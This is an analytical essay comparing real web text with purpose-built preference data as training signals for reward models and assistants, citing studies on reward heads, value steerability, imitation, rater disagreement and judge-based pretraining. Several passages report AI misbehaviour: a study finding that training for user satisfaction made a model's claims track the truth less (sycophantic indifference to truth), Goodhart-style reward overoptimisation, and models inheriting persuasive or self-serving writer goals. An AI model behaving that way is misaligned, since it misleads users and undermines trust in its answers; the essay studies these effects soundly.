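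Li and colleagues made a more direct comparison using images. They trained one scoring head on 15,000 pairs of real and altered captions, and another on 15,000 curated preference pairs. The head trained on real and altered captions was 3 to 4 points more accurate on one benchmark and 2 to 5 points more accurate on another. Training the whole model on the curated pairs raised its accuracy by 11 points, so those pairs contained more than a small head could learn. Still, the comparison between the two heads shows that a curated pair isn't always more useful than a pair made from real text by a simple edit.

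### An untrained scorer gets most of the gain

A reward model matters most when another model trains on its scores. Fan and colleagues used their 7-billion-parameter Qwen reward model to train two Llama chat models on competition problems from MATH and school word problems from GSM8K. The training compared scores within groups of eight answers, as in Reinforcement Pre-Training. For comparison, they repeated the training with two Skywork reward models and with the same Qwen model before it was trained on any web pages, when its scoring head was still random.

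The table gives the percentage of test problems that each chat model solved:

| Source of the reward | MATH, 3B model | GSM8K, 3B model | MATH, 8B model | GSM8K, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 26.8 | 78.9 | 42.3 | 87.6 |
| Qwen with an untrained head | 39.9 | 81.2 | 42.8 | 87.9 |
| Qwen trained on web pages | 42.0 | 82.3 | 43.7 | 88.6 |
| Skywork, 3B | 43.9 | 81.9 | 46.5 | 88.4 |
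| Skywork, 8B | 41.9 | 83.3 | 44.7 | 88.2 |

In the first column, the web-trained reward model raised accuracy by 15.2 points, while the untrained one raised it by 13.1. Learning from web pages therefore accounts for about 2.1 points. In the other columns it added between 0.7 and 1.1. The smallest of these differences amounts to about nine of GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Fan and colleagues also took each figure from the best of five passes through the training data, which makes small differences harder to trust. The web-trained model still did better in all four settings, which suggests it had learned something useful.

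A model can learn something from a random head because the head's scores can track real properties of an answer. The head takes a capable model's internal activations as input and always gives the same text the same score. The training runs limited answers to 512 tokens. If the random head happened to score shorter answers higher, more answers would have finished within the limit, and accuracy would have risen even though the reward contained no mathematics. This explanation is a guess, but some effect of this kind seems likely.

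The control also weakens the comparison with Skywork as evidence for real text. In several columns, Fan and colleagues' reward model performs about as well as one built on 26 million curated pairs. But the Skywork models beat the untrained head by only 2.0 and 4.0 points in the first column, and by less than that on GSM8K with the larger chat model. When a random scorer gets most of the available gain, we can't learn much from the test about the value of 26 million preference pairs. MATH with the larger chat model separates the reward models better, since the untrained head gained only 0.5 points there, compared with 1.4 for the web-trained reward model and 2.4 and 4.2 for the Skywork models.

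### What the safety gain can show

RewardBench 2's safety questions test whether a reward model prefers responses that correctly comply with or refuse a request. Pages of mathematics contain few dangerous requests, so the 5.4-point gain is unlikely to come from examples of people handling them well. The reward model may have learned something more general, such as preferring a reply that fits the request.

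It may also have learned something irrelevant, such as a preference about length. Length decided the scores of Li and colleagues' two heads in one category of their benchmark, safety and bias. Fan and colleagues' safety gains also showed no clear pattern as batch size increased (3.4 points at 8, 8.3 at 16 and 5.4 at 32), whereas their mathematics gains rose with every increase.

The safety tasks in the best-of-N experiments are even narrower. In one, ToxiGen, a model answers yes or no to whether a statement is hateful. When a reward model picks among 32 such answers, the result depends only on which word it scores higher. This is a useful test of whether the reward model can recognise hateful statements, but it is only weak evidence of how an assistant would treat someone who made one. The other task, IFEval, checks whether a response follows explicit instructions, such as a required length.

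Training on mathematical pages didn't make this reward model worse at the benchmark's safety questions, even though earlier work had suggested that training for reasoning can weaken safety. The results don't show that people on the web demonstrate safe conduct, or that a reward model would learn it from them.

The experiments also don't test what a reward model would learn about deference or persuasion. Fan and colleagues chose mathematics because it is easy to separate from everything else, and they acknowledge that its logical structure may make the right continuation less uncertain than in other writing. Reviews and political arguments, whose writers are often trying to win readers over, would be a much harder test than solutions to quadratic equations.

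### Post-training and the range of views

Supporters of real text can also point to what happens when developers replace it with a narrower standard. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models towards one side of a disagreement about values and measured whether they could still take the other side. They used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, written by GPT-4 and reviewed by research students. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it flexible. Each question offers two reasonable actions, representing opposite sides of one of six cultural values, such as individualism versus collectivism.

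1. The researchers choose a value and one of its sides, and train a copy of the model to select that side's action.
2. They give the model new questions without mentioning either side, and record its default choice. Some of these questions concern work and family, two topics that they left out of training altogether.
3. They ask the model to answer according to one side, then according to the other. A question counts as steerable only if the model follows both instructions.
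4. They describe each side and ask which action matches it. This measures recognition, whether or not the model would choose that action itself.

The Llama-3.1 results are averages over twelve runs, one for each side of the six values. After fine-tuning on example answers, the models chose the trained side by default on 100% of new questions. The share of steerable questions fell from 88% to 0.9%, and recognition fell from 76% to 11%. The models had largely lost the ability to follow the other view, even when the prompt explicitly asked for it.

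The loss was smaller when the models answered in their own words. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral and 7 as full agreement with the requested side. When the models were asked to argue for the side that training opposed, their average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so they could still argue for it, though less fully.

People who favour real text count this as evidence for their view because a large body of writing contains both travellers who plan and travellers who improvise. A model that learns to predict that writing has to represent both, and its range begins to narrow when a developer picks one as correct. Dierking and colleagues also cite earlier work in which released instruction-tuned models were less steerable than the base models they came from.

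Preference training can narrow a model even when the raters disagree. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best possible result has the form

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the starting model, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose the starting model gives two views equally often and the reward for one is 0.07 higher. With $\beta=100$, the odds of that view rise by a factor of $e^7$, or about 1,100, and the other view almost disappears. That reward gap and that $\beta$ are both within the range of Dierking and colleagues' experiments. When they trained reward models on preferences split 75 to 25 and used the strongest setting, the final models chose the majority's side 93% of the time, compared with 92% when preferences were unanimous. Next-token prediction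 would keep the minority view at 25%.

However, the study doesn't show that raters are the problem. The fall from 88% to 0.9% came from fine-tuning on example answers, without a reward model. GPT-4.1 mini also became less steerable after fine-tuning with ordinary next-token prediction. In these runs, every example took the same side. Real text could have the same effect on subjects where writers mostly agree.

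The damage was also fairly easy to repair. When Dierking and colleagues trained the narrowed Llama models on recognition questions alone, recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%, while the models still chose the trained side by default on 90% of questions. A developer can therefore give a model a definite default without losing its ability to represent other views.

The effect was weaker on survey questions that divide very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. Training towards one group lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. Dierking and colleagues designed their experiments to isolate a one-sided signal and caution that real post-training usually combines many objectives.

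The argument from diversity also supports only some real-continuation rules. Next-token prediction can preserve minority views, but this advantage is lost when a developer uses a reward model trained on web pages for reinforcement learning, because the formula above applies to its scores too. Fan and colleagues set out to test whether web documents alone could teach a reward model to produce "mode-seeking behaviors", in which a language model concentrates on a few high-scoring answers. That may be desirable in mathematics, where most problems have one right answer, but for a question about planning a trip it would remove much of the variety that made real text appealing.

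## The case that imitation copies conduct, not values

When someone answers a question about a squealing engine with "It's the belt", we learn what one person wrote, but not whether it was a good reply. A descriptive claim is about how people behave, and a normative claim is about how they should behave or what they approve of. Critics of imitation hold that real text mostly provides descriptive facts, and that a developer who rewards a model for matching it is treating those facts as norms. They have several arguments for this, some much easier to answer than others.

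### Behaviour alone does not reveal a standard

People post guesses they could have checked and insults they later regret. A real-continuation rule gives these the same credit as their best work.

*Large language models can provide "normative assumptions" for learning human preferences* builds on its author's earlier proof that nobody can deduce the goals of a possibly irrational agent from its behaviour alone. A chess player who wins may have wanted to win and played well, or may have wanted to lose and been bad at losing. The moves are the same in both cases, so an observer has to add an assumption about how goals and mistakes combine. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, questioned how much this matters in practice, since it would be ridiculous to suppose that Garry Kasparov was trying to lose when he won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997. The post agrees, and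 suggests that language models could supply the assumptions that people unconsciously make about one another.

Defenders of real text can reasonably reply that people also write down what they think of each other's conduct. Russell (2023), in the talk *How Not To Destroy the World With AI*, describes the written record as people doing things and other people being upset about it, all of which is useful evidence about what people want. If one forum user gives bad advice and three others correct it, the thread contains the standard as well as the mistake. But a real-continuation rule rewards the bad advice where it appears, just as it rewards the corrections further down. Russell proposes a machine that starts out uncertain about human preferences and learns about them from behaviour, without copying that behaviour.

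In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build this difference into the training data. Their system would store most text as a record that someone claimed something, with the source and date. It would reserve plain factual statements for direct measurements, completed computations, proofs and hypotheses whose truth is still to be estimated. For the Feynman thread, the data would record that a user wrote that light takes the quickest path. The model would separately estimate the probability that light does so, using all the evidence.

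That is the most direct answer to the critique so far, but it abandons the real-continuation rule as a standard of quality. It is also unfinished, because Bengio and colleagues specify what the conversion step must achieve but give no algorithm for it. A system that can accurately estimate how likely a statement is to be true still needs a standard for how to talk to the person who asked.

### A writer's aims are not an assistant's

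People usually write to get something. In a 2023 interview for *Radio Davos*, a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell points out that politicians often give speeches to win office and that academics often write to look authoritative. Someone in a chat room may be trying to get a date. A model with similar goals would be good at producing similar text, so Russell thinks it reasonable to assume that training gives models such goals.

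How bad it would be for a model to copy a human goal depends on the goal. Russell's talk distinguishes common goals, which satisfy everyone no matter who achieves them, from indexical goals, which are tied to the person who has them. Anyone can paint a wall that Russell wants painted, but if Russell wants coffee, a robot that copies the goal and drinks the coffee itself is no help. The talk concludes that "Imitation learning is not alignment". Russell's 2023 slides, *Safe AI*, add that even pursuing a common goal such as mitigating climate change could be very bad.

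The shop that wrote "Thousands of happy sleepers think so" had an indexical goal, because it benefits only if the customer buys its mattress. An assistant answering the same question isn't selling a mattress, and the customer wants to know whether this one is worth the price.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) gives a reason to doubt that models pick up writers' traits directly. The post is mainly about ability, and argues that predicting a text can be harder than writing it. In one example, an actress who knows a person well enough to predict their mistakes can play that person on stage without being as prone to error herself. Similarly, a model could predict a sales pitch without wanting to sell anything.

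A commenter on the post objected that its argument shows only that the training task is prediction, not what the trained model is like. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point by comparing models with people, who also predict what they will sense next. Neither Russell's inference nor the actress example settles what goals a model has. But if a reward model scores sales pitches highly, another model trained on its scores will learn to write them, whether or not either model has goals.

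### Conditioning on good authors

The main reply to both arguments is that a developer can choose whom to imitate. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) treats a language model as a predictor of what its data collection would record. A prompt works as a condition, and the model predicts what would follow if that text really existed. Fine-tuning can also work as a condition. A developer who wants careful answers should therefore set up a situation in which a careful person is writing.

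Given only the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 began by explaining that there is no single solution. When the prompt also said that the document was a technical report from ARC, an alignment research group, the model wrote an introduction that promised a full solution. The added words shifted the model's prediction only towards a document that claims to solve the problem.

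That result shows the main limit of the approach. A developer can condition on what a page looks like, but not directly on whether its author is right. A prompt saying that a mechanic with 20 years' experience wrote the reply selects for replies whose authors claim that experience, and some of those authors have never worked as mechanics. Hubinger and colleagues suggest training on text labelled with its true date and web address, which would help rule out parody and fiction, but the label is still only another observation and could be wrong.

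Asking for outstanding text creates a different problem, because the model becomes more likely to imitate a machine as more of the best text comes from machines. In chess, an exceptionally strong game would almost certainly have come from two people in 1990, but from a computer by 2022. In another of the team's tests, GPT-3.5 ended an article about the future of AI by saying that an AI writer had written it.

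*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that a prompt can lead a model to imitate any of the many kinds of people in the training data, and that developers cannot anticipate every prompt. Conditioning still seems useful, particularly where readers can identify reliable authors. But someone has to judge which authors are good, and treating real continuations as the right answer was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

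### Copying confidence without the grounds

Good authors also know things that they don't write down. Suppose that 100 drivers describe the same squeal in the same words, and each gets a reply from a friend who has inspected the car. Sixty friends write "It's the belt", forty write "It's the pulley", and all of them are right. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly will give the two replies in the same proportions, always without qualification. If new cars have the same mix of faults, it will be wrong 48% of the time. The best reply it could give is "Probably the belt, but check the pulley", but none of the friends wrote that because they had inspected the cars and knew which part was at fault.

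*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows that the error can grow once the model has answered. In its simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows which box has the prize always opens that box. A model that has watched the expert, but was never told where the prize was, picks each box half the time. But in its data the opened box always contained the prize, so after making its own random choice, the model predicts a prize with certainty.

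The mistake comes from treating its own action as evidence about the hidden facts. If $\theta$ is the hidden fact and $a$ is the action, the two ways of updating are

$$P(\theta\mid a)\propto P(\theta)\,P(a\mid\theta) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\theta\mid \mathrm{do}(a))=P(\theta)$$

The left formula is correct when an informed expert acts, and the right one when the model acts without knowing $\theta$. After the model writes "It's the belt", the left formula raises the probability of a faulty belt from 60% to 100%, while the right one leaves it at 60%. A model that uses the left formula would then explain which belt to buy.

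Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines, in which the best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert they modelled chose the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. When the imitator treated its own choices as the expert's, it settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs they show. In one run it chose machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it won only five times. It counted each choice of machine 3 as six-to-one evidence that machine 3 was the best, because an expert would choose it six times as often if it were. A loss was only three-to-one evidence against, so choosing machine 3 and losing still doubled the imitator's odds that it was the best. When the researchers stopped counting the imitator's own choices as evidence, it ended up mostly on the right machine in all three runs.

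Ortega and colleagues show that recorded demonstrations are not enough in general, however many there are. Their remedy is to let the model act, ask an expert who knows the hidden facts what they would have done at that point, and train the model on the answer. Web text can't provide such answers, because the writer isn't there to respond to what the model did.

The best reply, also in their paper, is that the problem disappears if the context reveals nearly everything the writer knew, because the two formulas then give almost the same result. A competition mathematics problem usually contains all the information needed to solve it, so the mathematical texts behind many of the good results for real-continuation rules are a favourable case. A forum question about an engine is a much less favourable one.

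Conditioning on good authors could make this problem worse. Ortega and colleagues note that conditioning on success also gives a model false information about the hidden facts, since success depends on them. For example, someone who prompts a model for the reply that fixed a car is asking for the words of a person who had found the fault, which the model may not know. Better-informed authors draw on more facts that the model may lack.

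### Likeness as a target

Imitation is attractive for safety. In *Against mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it, so it would not plot to take over the world unless its user would. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine six arguments that an advanced imitator of humans could cause human extinction, and conclude that all six are flawed. This is a serious point in favour of imitation, but an assistant that would not cause extinction can still give bad advice.

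Christiano objects that real systems can't copy people exactly, and the closest copy may be useless. Suppose a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot needs ten seconds to stack them, but it can knock them over just as the person does. The person never stacks slowly, so a slow success doesn't resemble anything in the data. By many natural measures of similarity, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the blocks over every time.

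The engine example has the same structure. The model can't inspect the car, so it can't do what the friends did. It could say what it doesn't know, but the friends never did that. Christiano's most obvious remedy is to replace imitation with maximising something, such as a rater's score for how well an action achieves what the person intended. This again requires judging what was worth copying.

A second problem arises even when a model could copy people exactly, because choosing the text with the highest likeness score is different from drawing a typical text. Hubinger and colleagues mention that when an early OpenAI base model always chose the most probable next token, it often repeated itself or recited memorised passages, unlike ordinary writing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the general problem, known as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks a goal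 stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard enough. In its example, which is probably invented, a factory with a quota for the number of nails makes huge numbers of tiny, useless ones.

The reply is that developers can control how strongly they optimize for the reward. Hubinger and colleagues treat reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the starting model as another form of conditioning. If the reward is the ideal likeness score with the starting model's own texts as negatives, the optimal model has the same form as after one round of self-play fine-tuning, with $\beta$ in place of $1/\lambda$. At $\beta=1$ it matches real writing exactly. A larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty, and the model overshoots. At $\beta=5$, a model that started out hedging 10% of the time would hedge 99% of the time, although people hedge only 30%. Developers can therefore avoid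 extremes in principle, but only if they have an accurate score and match the penalty to it. Few would choose $\beta$ for this purpose, since they usually want the reward to change the model as much as it usefully can.

### Predicting people after post-training

If what people do differs from what they approve of, training a model on what they approve of should make it worse at predicting what they do, at least in situations where they do things they wouldn't recommend. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) tested this in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* with 120 pairs of models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained model from the same provider.

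The main data were 10,050 decisions by people in four kinds of multi-round game:

- In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to split a sum of money that lost value each round.
- In persuasion, a buyer decided over 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale, good product or bad.
- In negotiation, a buyer and a seller exchanged price offers, and either could leave to deal with someone else.
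- In repeated matrix games, players chose between two options for ten rounds, for example whether to cooperate or defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

For each decision, the researchers gave a model the rules and the history so far, and recorded the probability it assigned to each possible choice. They then measured how closely these probabilities correlated with people's actual choices. They left out a pair of models if either put less than 80% of its probability on the available choices, or if both had correlations below 0.3, which left 235 comparisons.

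They ran the same kind of test on two simpler sets of decisions. One contained 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions. The other contained 1,001 choices between two lotteries, such as a 60% chance of $10 or an 80% chance of $7, with smaller prizes otherwise. The table shows how many pairs each type of model won:

| Decisions | Base model predicted better | Post-trained model predicted better |
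|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All multi-round games | 213 | 22 |
| One-shot matrix games | 14 | 57 |
| Lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won the multi-round games by nearly ten to one, but post-trained models won the one-shot games by 4.1 to 1 and the lotteries by 2.2 to 1. Within bargaining games, post-trained models won 61 to 32 in the first round, but base models won 82 to 4 from the second round onwards. The same switch occurred in negotiation and persuasion.

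Prompt format doesn't explain the result. Base models still won by about five to one whether both models in a pair received plain text or the chat format that suits post-trained models. In bargaining and negotiation, they won 105 to 3 when the prompt asked what a human would do. The gap also grew with model size. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion.

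Shapira and colleagues explain this as a normative bias. Post-training rewards answers that raters like, such as fair and cooperative ones. Over many rounds, though, people bluff, and they retaliate against opponents who have treated them badly. In a single round they have no history to react to, so their choices stay closer to the textbook answer. Post-training made the models better at predicting one-shot games and lotteries, so it did not simply damage them. This is good evidence that a model of what people do differs from a model shaped by what people approve of, and that post-training moves a model from the first towards the second.

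The evidence for approval in particular is less direct, because nobody asked raters what they thought of the moves. For one-shot games, the researchers compared predictions with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. The correlation with the equilibrium was 0.28 for base models' predictions, 0.41 for post-trained models' predictions and 0.62 for people's choices. But the equilibrium in a single Prisoner's Dilemma is to defect, which a rater who likes cooperation would be unlikely to recommend. The post-trained models may therefore have learned textbook game theory as much as social approval.

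The evidence has other limits. The people were playing against language models, but nobody told them so beforehand. Participants in the matrix games knew only that they might face a person or an artificial agent. The models in all 120 pairs had openly available weights. Many of the pairs were closely related, so the 235 comparisons are not independent tests.

The study also doesn't show whether conduct or approval is the better target for an assistant. It measured how well models predict people, and a model that predicts people better doesn't necessarily give better advice. A researcher who wants to simulate how buyers react to a dishonest seller should probably use a base model. But a buyer who asks for advice needs to know whether to trust the seller, and an assistant that retaliates the way a person would doesn't help with that.

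Training a model for human approval isn't a safe default either. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured how closely a model's claims followed the facts it had been shown, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. The association fell from 0.575 before reinforcement learning from human feedback to 0.269 after training that favoured users' immediate satisfaction. The model's answers to multiple-choice questions suggested that it could still mostly tell what was true, but it had become less committed to saying so.

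## The case for purpose-built preference data, and for combining the two

None of the friends in the engine example wrote "Probably the belt, but check the pulley", so no amount of their text would make that reply the right answer. A developer building preference data can have a model write that reply, pair it with "It's the belt", and tell raters to prefer the one that admits what its writer can't know. Supporters of purpose-built data want values to come from written decisions like this one, so that other people can read them, object to them and get them changed.

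The data can also cover situations that rarely come up in forum threads or elsewhere on the web. For example, *Value Imprint* (Obi, Pant et al., 2024) quotes an exchange from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic preference dataset. The user wants to rob their dentist after work, and the assistant replies that this is a bad idea because robbery is a crime.

### How a preference dataset is made

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual steps companies follow to collect this data. Values can enter at each step.

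1. The developer gathers prompts from raters or real users. If nobody asks about a subject, the data contains no judgements about it.
2. Models write two or more candidate answers to each prompt. Developers prefer to use the model they are training or a close relative, because each model has its own habits.
3. The developer writes instructions for the raters. The ones for OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early assistant, ran to several pages on ranking answers by how helpful, truthful and harmless they were.
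4. Raters or a judge model compare the answers. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers per prompt, according to the course slides *Preference Annotation & RLHF* (2025). Some forms allow a tie, but Anthropic's early one offered eight grades and no tie, which forced a choice.
5. The developer usually reduces each comparison to "chosen" and "rejected". This discards how strongly the rater felt. "Chosen" also means only that an answer was better than the alternatives shown, and all of them may have been wrong.

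The candidate answers limit what raters can express, because raters can't show a preference on something the answers don't differ on. The rejected texts matter so much under a real-continuation rule for the same reason. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared two datasets whose makers gave raters the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's makers sampled answers from 21 different models, and the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's makers asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed in what they recommended. PRISM's raters had little chance to express a view on, say, luxury versus budget travel, whatever their instructions.

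Labs normally keep their instructions to raters private, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a companion to the book. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. According to the book, as of 2026 no open model had come with fully open human preference data and the methods behind it. Without both, nobody outside a company can check whether a model's behaviour follows from what the company told its raters. Written values are therefore an advantage only if developers publish them, which most have not done.

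### What it costs

People often give expense as the reason to avoid preference data. The estimates that Fan and colleagues made at GPT-4o prices include two well-known datasets:

| Dataset | Pairs | Writing answers | Judging | Total per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,025 | $1,444 | $726 | 0.64 cents |
| UltraInteract | 161,927 | $1,218 | $616 | 1.13 cents |

UltraInteract costs more per pair because its prompts and answers are about twice as long in total.

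Human raters cost far more than model judges. A personal blog post, *The Economics of Alignment*, puts human labels at $0.30 to $0.67 per pair. That is a weak source, but even at the lower rate, judging UltraFeedback would cost about $102,000, and at the higher rate $228,000. Lambert puts a fairly small contract with a data company at about $500,000, with deliveries over six weeks and much of the early data discarded. The claim that preference data is expensive is therefore true only when people do the judging.

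Using models as judges is cheap, but it can bias the data. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning says that, as a rule of thumb, human data has high noise and low bias, while data from models has low noise and high bias. Random mistakes by many raters tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a single judge model's bias doesn't, because it affects every pair. Another chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that model-made preference data performs about as well in academic work, although leading labs still treat their human data as a competitive advantage. Ai2's *Hybrid Preferences* found that people and models do poorly on different comparisons, so it sends each pair to whichever is likely to judge it better.

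### When raters disagree

An instruction can settle what raters should value only if they apply it the same way. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000), two datasets in which several people judged each pair. They counted a pair as diverging if raters disagreed about which answer was better, unless everyone had only a slight preference or none. Raters diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

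The researchers then read samples of these pairs to find out why raters disagreed. Most of the disagreements came from taste or from unclear prompts. Length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2. For example, raters disagreed over whether a 356-word answer or a 53-word answer was better for a question about giving a gold or a silver necklace. Mistakes in an answer contributed to only 14% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

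Reward models tend to hide such splits. Zhang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores, combined across raters for each answer. Where raters agreed, the reward model scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average. Where some raters strongly preferred one answer and others strongly preferred the other, the average gap was still 1.34 points. An assistant trained on these scores will learn a firm preference where people disagree. A reward model that predicts a range of scores instead of a single number was better at recognising contested pairs.

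Real text has this problem too, since a thread seldom records how many readers would have preferred a different reply. A dataset with several raters per pair at least records the disagreement, as long as the developer keeps the individual labels. The original releases of both these datasets included only the combined labels.

### Criteria nobody wrote down

Raters also apply standards that aren't in their instructions. Movva and colleagues searched seven datasets for these standards without specifying them in advance.

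1. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracted one answer's list from the other's.
2. They trained a small network to describe each difference using 32 features, of which only about four apply to a typical pair.
3. A language model read pairs in which a feature was strong and described it in words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers dropped descriptions that failed a check on new pairs.
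4. They measured how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

On LMArena, a public site where people compare answers from two chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. When the researchers read the pairs with the strongest refusals, they found that the refusing answer had usually been right to refuse and that the other often contained unsafe content. In HH-RLHF, by contrast, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered an answer's chance of winning by 14 points. Flippant jokes helped answers on Reddit but hurt them in HH-RLHF. Developers often merge such datasets, so they may be training models on contradictory standards.

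Some of these patterns probably don't reflect anyone's values. In Community Alignment, answers did 34 points worse when they mentioned environmental sustainability, although 75% of the raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning. The researchers think raters objected because sustainability had nothing to do with the prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise the subject in answers where it is relevant.

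These problems are easier to repair in preference data than in web text. Movva and colleagues took the 1,000 LMArena pairs with the strongest refusals and swapped the chosen and rejected replies. A reward model trained on the corrected data scored 46.2% on RewardBench 2's safety questions, up from 8.9%, which was well below chance, and did about as well as before on everything else. A developer can't make the same repair to cut-up web pages, because swapping a bad reply with the ending of an unrelated page would reward nonsense. The repair also replaced the raters' value judgments with the researchers', although most people would agree with the researchers about toxic requests.

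Obi and colleagues sorted preference data into seven groups of values drawn from philosophy journals. Five researchers labelled 6,501 examples from HH-RLHF by hand, assigning 37% to seeking information, 31% to wisdom and knowledge, and 3% to justice and rights. A classifier trained on these labels then sorted all of HH-RLHF and two other datasets. Justice and rights made up only 0.04% and 0.17% of the other two. Obi and colleagues worry that models trained on such data will handle questions of justice badly.

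The audit's own figures suggest that it mostly shows what people asked about. In HH-RLHF, the classifier assigned 33.84% of chosen texts and 33.71% of rejected ones to wisdom and knowledge, and 1.76% of each to justice and rights. If a value is equally common in chosen and rejected texts, we can't tell from the totals whether raters favoured it. The audit is still useful, because a dataset with few questions about rights gives raters few chances to judge answers to them, but it doesn't show that raters cared less about justice than about facts.

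A single label also mixes several criteria. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models to tell HH-RLHF's chosen answers from its rejected ones, and none reached 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving the models explicit measures of length, refusal, toxicity and relevance raised the best score to 0.84. *Inverse Constitutional AI* uses a language model to infer from the labels a short list of written principles that would reproduce them. Critics could then dispute these principles even when the original instructions are secret, though a principle that predicts the labels isn't necessarily the one raters had in mind.

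### Values from the base model

Good labels still have to change a model that already ranks some answers above others, and reward models can inherit those rankings from pretraining, as the "Love" and "Freedom" example showed. Christian and colleagues tested this with 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. In the ten highest-scoring answers to the positive questions, Gemma-based reward models averaged five words about relationships and none about achievement, while Llama-based ones averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The pattern reversed on the negative questions, so the scores depended on the question as well as the word.

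When the researchers trained their own reward models, the gap between the two families stopped closing about a third of the way through training. Switching preference datasets made little difference, but using more data helped. Offsetting the gap took about 100,000 pairs, which would cost about $640 at UltraFeedback's estimated price, so collecting enough data looks affordable when a model judges the pairs.

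But it may not always work. Two reward models from another team still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 pairs. That team had used a technique to preserve the original model's language abilities, which may also have preserved its rankings. When Christian and colleagues compared the language models directly, the gap between the families generally grew with model size.

This counts against relying on preference data alone, but it doesn't favour real text, because the rankings were already there after pretraining. It suggests applying human judgement earlier, during pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues did this in 2023 by pretraining language models in line with human preferences. According to Christian and colleagues, they found that this worked better than aligning a model afterwards.

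### Self-improving pretraining

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin et al., Meta, 2026) takes this idea further by judging the real continuation against other texts instead of assuming it is the best.

1. A program cuts a web document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow.
2. The researchers collect candidate endings. These can include the original, a rewrite by an existing assistant model, and up to 16 attempts by the model in training.
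3. A judge model compares the candidates two at a time, and each gets a score equal to its share of wins. When the goal is safety or factual accuracy, the judge also grades each candidate separately.
4. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the chosen text and the lowest-scoring one the rejected text. Training then makes the first more likely relative to the second, with a loss like the one in self-play fine-tuning.

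A rewrite changes only the ending, so the model trains on text that moves from an ugly opening to something better. If a developer deleted unsafe pages instead, the model would get no such training.

The researchers tested this on a Llama model with 1.4 billion parameters, training separately for quality, factual accuracy and safety. The second column gives how often a judge preferred the trained model's text to the starting model's, and the other columns give average scores:

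| Training | Preferred to starting model | Factual accuracy | Safety | Standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 42.3 | 76.9 | 47.6 |
| Next-token prediction on filtered web text | 49.0% | 44.0 | 77.0 | 46.8 |
| Judge, for quality | 86.3% | – | – | 50.8 |
| Judge, for factual accuracy | 84.0% | 57.6 | – | 50.5 |
| Judge, for safety | 73.6% | – | 91.1 | 49.1 |

Part of the gain behind the 86.3% must come from the model learning to write what OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B rates highly, because GPT-OSS-120B judged quality with the same instruction in both training and the final test. Two other results depend less on this judge. The safety run used a different judge in training and still reached 73.6%, and scores on the standard tests, which have fixed answers, improved by 1.5 to 3.2 points. The test gains are much smaller than the 86.3% figure, but next-token prediction on the filtered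 text lowered the same scores.

The judge picked original endings and rewrites more often early in training, when the model's own attempts were poor, and picked the model's attempts more often as they improved. In the main quality and accuracy runs, the judge chose only among the model's 16 attempts, so the original ending was not a candidate. Real text still supplied the openings in those runs, but the judge's preferences determined what counted as a good ending.

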